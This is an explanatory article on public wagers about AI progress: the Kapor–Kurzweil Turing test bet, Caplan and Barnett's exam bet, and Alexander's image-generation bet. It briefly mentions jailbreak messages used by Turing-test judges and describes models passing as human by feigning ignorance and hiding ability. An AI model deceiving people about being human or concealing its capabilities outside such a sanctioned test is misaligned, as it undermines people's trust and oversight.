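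Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But it passed, with 17 judges correctly identifying the human at the end, 16 choosing the machine and 3 too unsure to count either way. With so few games, the result doesn't rule out that Finnish judges would be right about two times in three over many repeats of the test.

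The prompt was also new. The researchers gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model convincing, rather than writing a persona themselves. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had said of his own experiments that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can also work out what it takes, at least with some help on length.

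| Test | Time for each conversation | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading's contest, 2014 | 5 minutes | Contest judges | Eugene Goostman fooled 33% |
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | Up to 5 minutes, two at once | Students and online recruits | GPT-4.5 chosen over the human 73% of the time |
| Jones and Bergen, longer study | 15 minutes, two at once | Online recruits | GPT-5 chosen over the human 59% of the time |
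| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Finnish volunteers | 17 of 36 judges identified the human |
| The wager | 2 hours | Three people chosen by the committee | Not held |

The choice of judges may matter as much as the time they get. Jones and Bergen found no sign that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were better at spotting them. But interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. These tactics may have helped, or better interrogators may have happened to use them.

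In Finland, judges did worst when they relied on slang, grammar and style, and were then wrong more often than right. They did better when they tested for known limitations of language models. A judge who had read both papers would know to ignore typing errors and spend the two hours on something else. Kapor sits on the committee and can argue for such judges.

He could also argue for judges and foils who have a lot in common. The undergraduates in California were harder to fool than the online recruits, possibly because they could ask each other about places on campus. The rules don't forbid picking all six people from the same town or profession, as long as the judges don't know the foils.

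Jones and Bergen suggest tests that last an hour or more, use experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, and offer rewards for correct answers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that combines expert judges with two-hour interviews.

### Tacit knowledge after language models

In 2002, Kapor argued that a judge should ask about human experience, because a machine couldn't have learned about it from text. In Jones and Bergen's games, such questions were among the least effective. They suggest that these questions are easy for models because the training data is full of people describing being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Those descriptions may not capture everything people know about love, but they have been enough for a machine to convince a stranger that it is human in a 15-minute conversation.

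Kapor's argument is stronger when the experience being tested is more specialised. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts and slang right but couldn't convincingly discuss fear or the discipline of training. A committee could choose judges and foils who share a pursuit like climbing, and two hours is plenty of time for the judges to ask about more than facts and slang.

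Kurzweil was wrong about the method. He expected developers to use scans made from inside the brain's capillaries, with reading as the last stage of a machine's education. GPT-4.5 was built without such scans, and language models depend far more on reading. He could still win with a machine he didn't foresee, as McCarthy could have in his bet with Levy. Kurzweil was closer than Kapor on how much a machine could learn from reading, the point on which Kapor had been most specific.

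### Where the bet stands

The bet is still open. Neither the Long Now Foundation nor the bettors appear to have announced a committee or a test session, and no published experiment meets the terms.

Kurzweil still predicts 2029. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he had expected computers to be powerful enough in that year to achieve what people can do, and that progress was on schedule. On the podcast network TWiT, he described artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", and said that AI wasn't there yet but was on track for 2029. That standard is far higher than passing for an ordinary person in a chat, and the bet doesn't require it. In a review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Christopher Wink distinguishes the Turing test "as we once knew it", which chatbots have passed, from the more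 rigorous version in the bet.

Kapor has apparently said little about the bet in public since "Not at all" in 2014. He hasn't conceded, and he doesn't have to before the end of 2029.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would complete the bet's test before 2030. In July 2025, Manifold traders had given Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning. Some of the gap may come from the three months between the two figures, but the rules also differ. The Manifold market resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, while Barnett's Metaculus question is about whether an AI completes the test.

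Those rules could lead to different answers. If a machine passed a valid session in December 2029 but the foundation took months to confirm it, the Metaculus question could resolve before the Manifold market. If Kapor conceded without a test, Kurzweil would win on Manifold, but the Metaculus administrators would have to decide whether an AI had completed the test.

Manifold traders also have little reason to correct a price that looks too low. Someone who believed the 85% figure and bought at 60% would expect to gain about 42% in play money over nearly four and a half years, or roughly 8% a year. A trader can probably do better on questions that resolve next month.

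Forecasts on another Metaculus question suggest that 85% was on the high side. In October 2025, the median forecast from 175 forecasters was that an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test on 10 May 2029, which implies a little over a 50% chance of a pass by the end of that year. The two tests differ, and some forecasters may have answered only one of the questions, but Metaculus users seem to have been much more confident when the question mentioned Kapor and Kurzweil than when it described a demanding test.

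The results published since then make it more likely that a machine could seem as human as the foils, but the other obstacles remain. A committee still has to meet, and even a perfect imitator would have only a 59% chance of passing each session, so it could need several attempts. A forecast of 85% makes sense for someone who expects Kurzweil to use his early sessions, expects the machine to seem more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did, or expects Kapor to concede. Someone who expects a single session at the last minute should make a forecast closer to that of the Manifold traders.

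### Failing by being too capable

Critics have long objected that the test rewards imitation more than intelligence. *Learning to Play* points out that people sometimes behave unintelligently, and that some intelligent behaviour, such as doing complicated sums quickly and correctly, is inhuman. A machine could therefore fail because it is too good. This happens in practice. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Bergen told UC San Diego's news site that the successful models won by making the mistakes a person would make. Kurzweil's own book makes a similar point, according to Wink's review, which describes current AI as having to play dumb to pass for a person.

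In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) recognized that the test would be harder for a machine than for a person. The machine has to defend a made-up life, which even people find harder than defending a real one. An AI would therefore have to surpass human intelligence to pass, and he wrote, "that's what I'm betting on." Since he knew about this disadvantage in 2002, he can't fairly complain about it if he loses.

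His reply settles what is fair between the two bettors, but not what others should conclude from a failure. If a machine lost in 2029 because a judge noticed it knew too much about medieval law, Kapor would win the money without having been right about what machines can't learn. A pass would be more informative, because a program like ELIZA would be very unlikely to get through 24 hours of interviews with three judges trying to expose it.

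Excess ability may not hurt Kurzweil's chances much, because a machine can hide it. GPT-4.5 needed only a description of a shy young person to raise the rate at which judges took it for a human from 36% to 73%, and ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions. If a machine did keep failing because it was too capable, Kurzweil could ask to change the rules because they no longer served Turing's purpose, but Kapor would have to agree.

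## Bryan Caplan's wager that no AI would earn A's on his exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Bettor's Oath, gave ChatGPT the midterm from his Fall 2022 labor economics course. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already do better than most of their students, but Caplan expected a C−, the grade he usually gives students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan called the software "only a little" amazing in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, which includes every answer with his marks and reasons.

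The exam had six true-or-false statements to explain, worth 10 points each, and two longer questions worth 20 each. One of the six asked whether mechanics' wages would definitely rise if the government began to license them and their work got no better. Caplan's answer was yes, because licensing keeps some mechanics out, and a smaller supply with the same demand means higher wages. ChatGPT answered no and got zero. Caplan admitted he knew he was grading ChatGPT's exam, but he already had an answer key and a curve based on his students' scores.

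Matthew Barnett, who researches AI trends at Epoch AI and had written the Metaculus question about the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, thought a D was remarkable. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he recalled that ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't produce a coherent answer to an economics question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Caplan that he was like someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it won only three games out of ten. Barnett offered to bet on how AI would do on Caplan's exams in the coming years, and Caplan accepted.

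Caplan's case rested on a base rate, which is how often something happens among similar cases. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that enthusiasm for AI "looks more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction". One reader replied that a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every important technology until it is obvious. The base rate also fits the bet badly, because a technology can disappoint investors for decades and still do well on economics exams.

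### The terms

| Point | What Caplan and Barnett agreed |
|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI gets an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms |
| Deadline | 30 January 2029 |
| Choice of AI | Barnett's |
| Attempts | One per exam |
| Grading | By Caplan, on the scale he uses for his students |
| Appeal | If Barnett suspects a flawed exam or unfair grading, he can go to Tabarrok or another economist both men accept, who can exclude the exam; Caplan's next most recent midterm replaces it |
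| Cancellation | If more than four exams are excluded, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back |
| Stakes | Caplan owes Barnett $500 if the AI succeeds; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which he paid in January 2023 |
| Death or incapacity | If either man can't comply, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 |

Kapor and Kurzweil left the judging to a committee, but Caplan grades the exams in his own bet. Barnett's protection is that he alone can appeal to Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam but can't raise a grade. Tabarrok is hardly neutral, since Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm to test Tabarrok's claim about AI. Caplan also can't easily win by writing harder exams, because his students take them too and he grades on a curve. If an exam is hard for everyone, the boundary for an A is lower. On the labor economics midterm, 60 points out of 100 were enough for an A.

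The agreement about money is less clear. Caplan already held $500 of Barnett's when they made the bet. If Caplan only had to return it after losing, Barnett would have risked $500 to win nothing. Presumably, then, Caplan has to return the $500 and add $500 of his own if he loses. The two men also wrote that they had adjusted the terms in advance for expected inflation. They didn't give the sums before the adjustment, so an outsider can't tell whether they started from even odds.

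If the total is $1,000, each man stands to gain or lose $500. Each would need a 50% chance of winning to break even if both paid in 2029, but Barnett paid six years early. At 4% interest, his $500 would have grown to about $633 by the deadline, so he needs a 63% chance of collecting the $1,000 to break even. Caplan has the use of the money in the meantime, so he needs only a 37% chance of winning. Barnett also bears the small risk that Caplan dies before grading the exams.

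Caplan and Barnett didn't say what the AI may use. Barnett could presumably pick one that searches the web, or give it Caplan's lecture notes, which would put it in the position of a student who had attended the course. They also didn't say whether Barnett could ask for the test early, fail, and try again with a newer model, since the rule of one attempt per exam might apply to any AI or only to the first one he chose.

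### GPT-4 takes the same midterm

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, gave it the labor economics midterm. Caplan graded its answers at 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He reported the result, "to my surprise and no small dismay", in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

Barnett had given GPT-4 the exam separately and marked it himself, trying to copy what he called Caplan's nitpicky style. He gave it a 66, also an A.

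| Question | Points available | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, separate run, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Paul Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing mechanics | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Steven Landsburg on immigration | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education | 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
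| IQ and the return to college | 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity | 20 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 73 | 66 |

Some of the difference between the last two columns arises because GPT-4 gave different answers in the two runs. On the question about credit markets, it answered "false" in the run Caplan marked and "true", the right answer, in Barnett's. With one attempt per exam, a few points depend on luck.

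Caplan and Barnett also differed in how harshly they marked. On the minimum wage, both of GPT-4's answers confused a rise in the demand for labor with a rise in the amount of labor employers want at a lower wage, and both predicted that low-paid workers would probably or possibly be worse off. Caplan took off 3 points and Barnett took off 12, partly because the answer he marked also played down the gain in employment. Across the two long questions, Caplan gave 32 points out of 40 and Barnett gave 17, even though Caplan had bet on a low grade. Barnett isn't an economist and warned that he might have made mistakes.

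### The worry about training data

Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, where he had posted the exam and his answer key in January. Friends who knew the field assured him that it couldn't have. Aaronson also noted in *On overexcitable children* that GPT-4's training data ended before the exam became public.

Concern about GPT-4's training data was reasonable because OpenAI hadn't disclosed what was in it. The AI critic Gary Marcus made a broader complaint in an interview that Econlib quoted. He thought nearly everything people wrote about the system ended up in its training data, including examples of its mistakes that critics like him posted, and that this made the system hard to study scientifically.

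Caplan dealt with the problem by using an exam that had never been online. It was for a new course, Economic Problems and Public Policies, so there were no old exams to learn from either. On 3 April, Caplan (2023) announced in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class. An A started at 50. He compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who doubted the resurrection until he touched Jesus's wounds.

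Because the exam was new, GPT-4 could not have memorised an answer key, but its training data may have included course material, such as the Caplan essay on unpaid internships that one question was about. This is a weak objection, since the students were supposed to have read the essay too.

### Two graded answers

One question on the new exam was about a pandemic. Without government action, the population would lose 1,000,000 years of life. Decisive action would cut the loss to 200,000 but make everyone's life 1% worse for a year. Caplan asked how large the population had to be for the action to do more harm than good. GPT-4 divided the 800,000 years saved by 0.01 years per person and got 80 million people. It received 15 points out of 15, as it would have from any competent grader.

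Another question gave Caplan much more discretion in grading. It asked whether effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, should fund a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and whether they should fund an experiment on one. GPT-4 answered that a basic income "might not have the same impact" as targeted giving, and that an experiment could produce useful evidence. Caplan gave the answer 10 out of 15. He called the first claim a gross understatement, and wrote that GPT-4 had missed the real purpose of an experiment, which in his view was to convince believers that the policy was misguided.

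Readers objected that Caplan was taking off points for disagreeing with his politics. The objection had some merit, because an effective altruist who didn't already know the result could want the experiment for exactly the reason GPT-4 gave. A student who had attended the lectures would have known what Caplan wanted to hear. But GPT-4 still got 10 out of 15 on that answer, or 67%, and an A needed only 56% overall. Caplan would have had to take off another 25 points to lower GPT-4's grade from an A to a B, so his opinions affected the score but didn't put the grade at risk.

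### Why Caplan didn't concede

By early April 2023, Caplan had changed his mind about AI. After decades of enthusiasts crying wolf, he wrote on Twitter, "GPT-4 is the wolf." In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said that it was reasonable to expect him to lose and that he was just "hoping to get lucky". The interviewer said that an AI had already earned A's on five of six exams, but it had taken only two. Neither attempt was part of the six-exam test that the terms require, so Barnett had not won the bet.

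Caplan declined to concede because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck". He added that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. Aaronson thought he was holding out on a technicality, but admired how openly he had admitted his mistake. The Bettor's Oath requires losers to pay promptly, but it did not yet require Caplan to pay because he had not yet lost.

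Caplan was also right financially not to concede in March 2023. If he owed $1,000 on losing, conceding then would have cost him the full amount immediately, while waiting meant an 85–90% chance of paying it almost six years later. At 4% interest, $1,000 in January 2029 was worth about $800 in March 2023, so the expected cost of waiting was about $700. His betting record gave him another reason to wait. In 2020, Econlib had published his tally of 20 wins out of 20, and by the time of the Guardian interview he counted 23 out of 23.

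### The five-of-six rule

How good does an AI have to be to leave Caplan a 10–15% chance? Let *p* be its chance of an A on any one exam, and suppose the exams are independent. It can succeed by getting six A's, or by missing one exam, which can happen in six ways. Its chance of success is therefore

*P* = *p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*).

| Chance of an A on each exam | Chance that Barnett wins |
|---|---|
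| 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

If an AI had an 80% chance of getting an A on each exam, Caplan would still win the bet about one time in three. Barnett would have an even chance of winning if the AI's chance of an A on each exam were about 74%. Caplan's estimate in March 2023 implies a chance of between 88% and 91%.

Caplan wrote of his earlier view that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. Under the same formula, an even mix (*p* = 0.5) would have given Barnett an 11% chance of winning. After one exam, Caplan went from being almost certain he would win to almost certain he would lose. That is a big change to base on one result, but he had allowed six years for an improvement that took about three months.

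The exam results probably aren't independent, because the same person writes and grades all the exams. In the extreme case where all six results are the same, an AI with an 80% chance of an A on each exam would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 66% if the results were independent. At 90% per exam, the correlation makes almost no difference.

The appeal could matter more. Suppose the AI gets four A's and Barnett persuades Tabarrok to exclude one of the other two exams. The AI then takes a replacement, and an A on it would bring the total to five. If Barnett could count on one such appeal, an AI with an 80% chance of an A on each exam would win him the bet 85% of the time. The terms allow up to four exclusions before the bet is cancelled, although Tabarrok would presumably want a better reason than a low grade.

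### Landsburg's and Aaronson's exams

Steven Landsburg, the economist whose remark on immigration appears in Caplan's midterm, got a very different result with nine 10-point questions from recent final exams in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90, and GPT-4, which a reader ran for him, scored 4. Two days after Caplan announced the best score in his class, Landsburg (2023) concluded in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that his students could stop worrying about AI outdoing them anytime soon.

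The standard answer to Landsburg's questions is wrong. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears, both at the same price. You would enjoy either equally and want to buy whichever is better for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear, because textbooks teach that competition is efficient and monopoly isn't. But a competitive industry charges what the last pear costs to produce, while a monopolist charges more than the last apple costs. Since the prices are equal, the apple must have used fewer resources, so buying it is better for society.

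A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also failed when tested on some of the questions. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) described the questions as technically easy but tricky, because an answer taken from the textbook is almost certainly wrong.

Caplan's midterm relied more on recall. GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what an author had argued, but only 21 points out of 40 on the other four true-or-false questions. If it had scored at the same rate on the two reading questions, its total would have fallen from 73 to 63.5, which is still narrowly an A. If Barnett had made the same bet with Landsburg, the results in 2023 would have given him little encouragement.

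Landsburg's answer key contained an error. One question asks how many of a town's 20 families leave after its grocery stores merge into a monopoly. Landsburg's answer was four, but he later admitted that he had used the wrong monopoly price. The right price is $7.50 a pound, up from $2 before the merger. By his own method, each family then loses about $45 of benefit from buying groceries. No family in his equations was willing to pay more than $25 in rent even before that loss, so everyone would leave. Landsburg wrote that he never penalises students for such slips and that GPT-4 had missed the economics entirely. Even so, an AI that worked through his numbers correctly would have disagreed with his key. Caplan and Barnett included an appeal to deal with this kind of flaw.

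Aaronson gave GPT-4 the final exam from his quantum computing course at the University of Texas at Austin, and it scored 69 out of 100, equivalent to a B. At his teaching assistant's suggestion, he then showed it the grading of one problem and invited it to argue for a higher grade. Aaronson writes in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* that it did so immediately. It argued for an extra point because its approach had been correct, while acknowledging that one answer was wrong.

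| Exam | Date of result | GPT-4's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, labor economics midterm | March 2023 | 73 of 100 | A |
| Caplan, public policy midterm | April 2023 | 74 of 90 | A |
| Landsburg, questions from economics finals | April 2023 | 4 of 90 | Fail |
| Aaronson, quantum computing final | April 2023 | 69 of 100 | B |

Models have improved a great deal since then. When an economist writing for Econlib posted a trick question about prices, a small OpenAI model failed it even after several hints, but readers found that OpenAI's stronger o1 model got it right. By September 2025, Aaronson was describing how GPT-5 had helped with a proof in his own research area (quoted in Willison 2025). It made mistakes, he told it why they were wrong, and after a few rounds it came up with something useful.

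Tabarrok reported in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (October 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved 98% of a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, for an average of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Nobody appears to have published results for a model this capable on Landsburg's full exam, but it would be surprising if such a model still got the pear question wrong.

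### What a grade measures

A student's exam grade is useful mainly for what it suggests about the student. Someone who can explain comparative advantage in a classroom without notes can probably apply it elsewhere, attended some lectures, and can meet a deadline. Caplan has argued in a book that employers value degrees mostly as a sign of such qualities and much less for what students learn. Most of these associations don't hold for an AI. In 2023, GPT-4 could outscore every student in Caplan's policy class and get almost nothing on Landsburg's exam, a combination few people would have.

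Readers raised a related objection when Caplan announced the bet. One expected AI to become extremely useful but doubted that passing exams was an economically useful task or that anyone would build an AI to do it. That reader would rather have bet on AI writing marketing copy or television scripts. Nobody ended up having to build an AI specifically for Caplan's exams, because a general-purpose model could already pass them.

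Caplan told the Guardian that GPT-4 had made him expect larger economic effects sooner, but he had expected so little before that the effects could be ten times as large and still not be huge. He pointed out that the telephone dates from the 1870s, and reliable calls to Europe took about 80 more years. He has a separate bet with Barnett against explosive economic growth.

AI has also made grades less informative about students. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave a take-home midterm in mathematical economics in 2026, and the average was 96, compared with between the 60s and the 80s in earlier years. Svrluga (2026) reported in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that many students gave the same strangely convoluted proof as ChatGPT, and that Serrano could see no explanation except massive cheating. This could affect the bet because Caplan has to grade the AI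 on the scale he uses for his students. If many of them used AI on an exam and he set the curve from their scores, the score needed for an A would rise towards what an AI can achieve. An exam taken in class on paper would largely avoid the problem.

### Where the bet stands

As of December 2026, the bet is still open. Caplan doesn't appear to have announced a concession or a payment, and neither man seems to have published an AI's results on the six exams. In April 2026, Caplan announced a new wager on whether the world will end by 2030 (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Bet On It). He wrote there that AI had developed much faster than most people expected, but did not mention his exams.

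The median forecast on Metaculus was that Caplan would first announce that he had lost a bet in January 2025, but the question was still open that February. At about the same time, Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance of winning the exam bet. The figure appears alongside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on a different wager, in which Barnett took the sceptical side and was expected to lose. A 7% chance for Caplan implies that an AI would get an A on each exam about 92% of the time. After nearly two more years of progress, 92% looks low for the best models. If Caplan wins, it will probably be because of the grading or because the test never takes place.

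Barnett can apparently ask for the test at any time but hasn't, and he hasn't explained why. Waiting lets him use a better model, which matters if he gets only one attempt. It also costs him little. At 4% interest, collecting $1,000 in December 2026 instead of January 2029 would be worth about $80, and Caplan would have to grade six exams before paying.

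## Scott Alexander's wager on image generation and his early claim of victory

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet that AI image generators would be able to draw certain complicated scenes by June 2025. Caplan refused to concede before the formal test, but Alexander made the opposite mistake and claimed victory in September 2022, almost three years too soon. He soon had to retract the claim, and several more rounds of grading followed before he won in 2025.

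The bet was about compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole with the right relations between them. Alexander had run into the problem while designing stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, a new image generator from OpenAI. One prompt asked for a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The model had to put the key in the raven's mouth rather than the woman's hand, and apply "stained glass" to the whole picture rather than to a window in the library. Alexander recalled in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that one attempt put a stained-glass window in a library, while another merged the woman and the bird into a "half-human, half-raven abomination".

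### What Alexander and Vitor disagreed about

Alexander thought that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, probably within months. Gary Marcus, the AI critic who later made a bet with Miles Brundage, thought the problem was much more fundamental. "Compositionality *is* the wall," he tweeted that April (quoted in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*). In his view, models that learn patterns from huge amounts of data get better at imitation without ever gaining a model of the world.

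In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander replied that GPT-3, which was about 100 times the size of GPT-2, had done much better on the kind of question Marcus used to expose GPT-2's weaknesses. He suspected that human understanding was made of deeper and deeper pattern-matching. Marcus offered to bet that he could find plenty of mistakes in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he also expected Marcus to find them. They disagreed about how far the improvement would eventually go, which testing a single new model could not settle.

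A commenter called Vitor objected more specifically that the problem was "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would take AI with roughly human-level general abilities. He reminded Alexander of an earlier forecast about the size of language models that had turned out far too high, and asked how they could turn their disagreement into a bet. Alexander proposed five prompts.

| Prompt | Style | Scene |
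|---|---|---|
| Raven | Stained glass | A woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth |
| Cat | Oil painting | A man in a factory looks at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Llama | Digital art | A child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail |
| Fox | 3D render | An astronaut in space holds a fox wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball |

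On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator that he or Vitor could get access to, and it would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct "in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would judge.

The stake was $100 each. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, gave it as $3,000 when it wrote about the bet in 2022, but this seems to be a mistake. Surge was responding to a post in which Alexander quoted the terms without the stake. Three years later, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he quoted a fuller version that includes "Loser pays winner $100", and he ended the post by asking Vitor for the money.

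### The claim after three months

Google had announced a stronger image generator, Imagen, in May 2022 but hadn't opened it to the public. A reader who worked there got permission to run Alexander's prompts. Imagen didn't generate images of people, so Alexander changed all the humans in the prompts to robots. By his count, Imagen got three prompts right, Parti (another Google model) got two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Parti got a third right on its 11th image, one over the limit.

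Alexander counted the cat, the llama and the farmer as Imagen's three successes. He was lenient about the farmer, which was a robot in a small hat, because he reasoned that Imagen would have drawn a good farmer if he had been able to ask for a human one.

The terms made no such allowance. They also set a single date for the test, so nothing that happened in September 2022 could formally settle the bet unless Vitor conceded, and Alexander didn't ask him to. Many readers told Alexander that the images still weren't right.

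### Surge AI's two tests

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, had ten of his raters judge whether each image matched its prompt. Surge sells this kind of evaluation, so the dispute was good publicity, but it also published the raters' reasons so readers could check them against the pictures. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat image. They split five to five on the best llama image, where some saw a globe on the animal's rear instead of a bell on its tail. They rejected the images for the other three prompts. No rater thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

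Surge also asked people to guess the prompts from the images, which stops them from seeing only what they expect. Nobody described the bell as being on the llama's tail, though one person saw it around the neck and another hanging from the snout. Surge then had 20 raters compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 without telling them which was which. The raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2.

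Surge, Edwin Chen's company, concluded that the bet should stay open, and Alexander agreed. In his retraction, which Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* reproduces, he wrote that most people accepted one or two of the prompts but not three, and he apologised to "Vitor and others". The terms named Gwern as the judge, but he apparently played no part. Surge became the adjudicator because Alexander accepted its verdict.

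*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, January 2024) reported a second test, in which five raters judged ten images per prompt from each of two newer models. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL·E 3 passed the cat prompt with nine images out of ten and the farmer prompt with two. None of its images for the other three prompts passed, so it fell one prompt short of the three the bet required.

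DALL-E 3 nearly succeeded with the fox. In one image, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut instead of being held. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but the fox wasn't clearly wearing lipstick. When Chen asked members of his image team to describe the two pictures, they said the first fox was floating and took the red shape at the second fox's mouth for a cherry or a tongue. If Chen had accepted either image, DALL-E 3 would have met the standard for Alexander to win.

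Forecasters had expected Chen to rule the other way. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win that year "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and its 85 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Alexander reports that prediction markets gave it 62%, and that some of their users were furious with Chen. Their bets had depended on how strictly one company would judge details such as lipstick and bells, as well as on how good the models would become.

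### The result in 2025

Google's Imagen 3 may have met the terms of the bet in late 2024. One of Alexander's readers said a Google model had done so in September but couldn't remember all the details. Someone else ran Imagen 3 in December, got only four images per prompt, and counted four successes out of five. Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 images from that month three out of five, which would have been enough to win. He failed the raven picture because it wasn't stained glass and the fox picture because the fox had no lipstick. He tried to get Chen to confirm the result, heard nothing, and decided to wait for the deadline.

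On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. A model that drew such scenes correctly 55% of the time would get all five right only about 5% of the time.

| Model | Date | Grader | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
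| DALL-E 2 | June 2022 | Alexander | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Imagen | September 2022 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Imagen, same images | 2022 | Surge AI | No | Yes | Split | No | No | 1 |
| DALL-E 3 | January 2024 | Surge AI | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Midjourney | January 2024 | Surge AI | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Imagen 3 | December 2024 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
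| GPT-4o | June 2025 | Gwern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

### Basketballs, hats and robots

Alexander gave the Imagen pictures three points, while Surge gave the same pictures one. The phrase "in every particular" made this kind of gap likely, because each prompt contains about five details and a grader can reject a picture over any of them. A grader who accepts each detail 90% of the time will accept all five only 59% of the time.

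The basketball caused problems in every round. Basketballs are normally orange, so asking for a red one tests whether a model will follow an unusual instruction, but red and orange shade into each other. Chen passed DALL-E 3 on the farmer prompt even though he thought its two red balls could have been more obviously red. A stricter grader would have failed it, leaving DALL-E 3 with one success out of five. Gwern accepted GPT-4o's ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the surrounding light when they judge an object's colour. If he had rejected the ball, GPT-4o would still have won with four successes.

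The prompt "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" was ambiguous. The cat is most naturally the one wearing the hat, but the man could be. When Surge asked raters in 2022 to compare models on this prompt, one thought Imagen was much better if the cat should have the hat and DALL-E 2 much better if the robot should. By 2024, Surge's raters agreed that the prompt more likely meant the cat. An ambiguous prompt is a bad test of whether a model can work out which words go together, because the model can fail by picking a reading the grader didn't have in mind. The fox prompt has the same flaw, and DALL-E 2 sometimes put the lipstick on the astronaut.

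Replacing the humans with robots had the largest effect on the score. Alexander could count the farmer only by excusing the robot for not looking like a farmer, and without that point Imagen would have scored two out of five even by his own grading. In 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to let robots stand in for people. Vitor replied that they had never agreed to this and that Alexander had simply done it.

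### Vitor's concession

Vitor conceded in July 2025 but objected to how Alexander had handled the bet. Alexander listed the complaints in *Open Thread 390*: he had changed the terms slightly to get round the models' limits, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and then claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander said Vitor was right and that he should have treated this as "a real bet against a real person".

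Vitor learned of the 2022 claim when he woke up to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over. Under the terms, Alexander was to announce the result on his blog. Vitor had no comparable audience and found it hard to push back. He also felt that Alexander had apologised to famous people but never to him, although the retraction did mention him by name. They could easily have avoided most of this by agreeing that neither would announce a result before the other had seen it.

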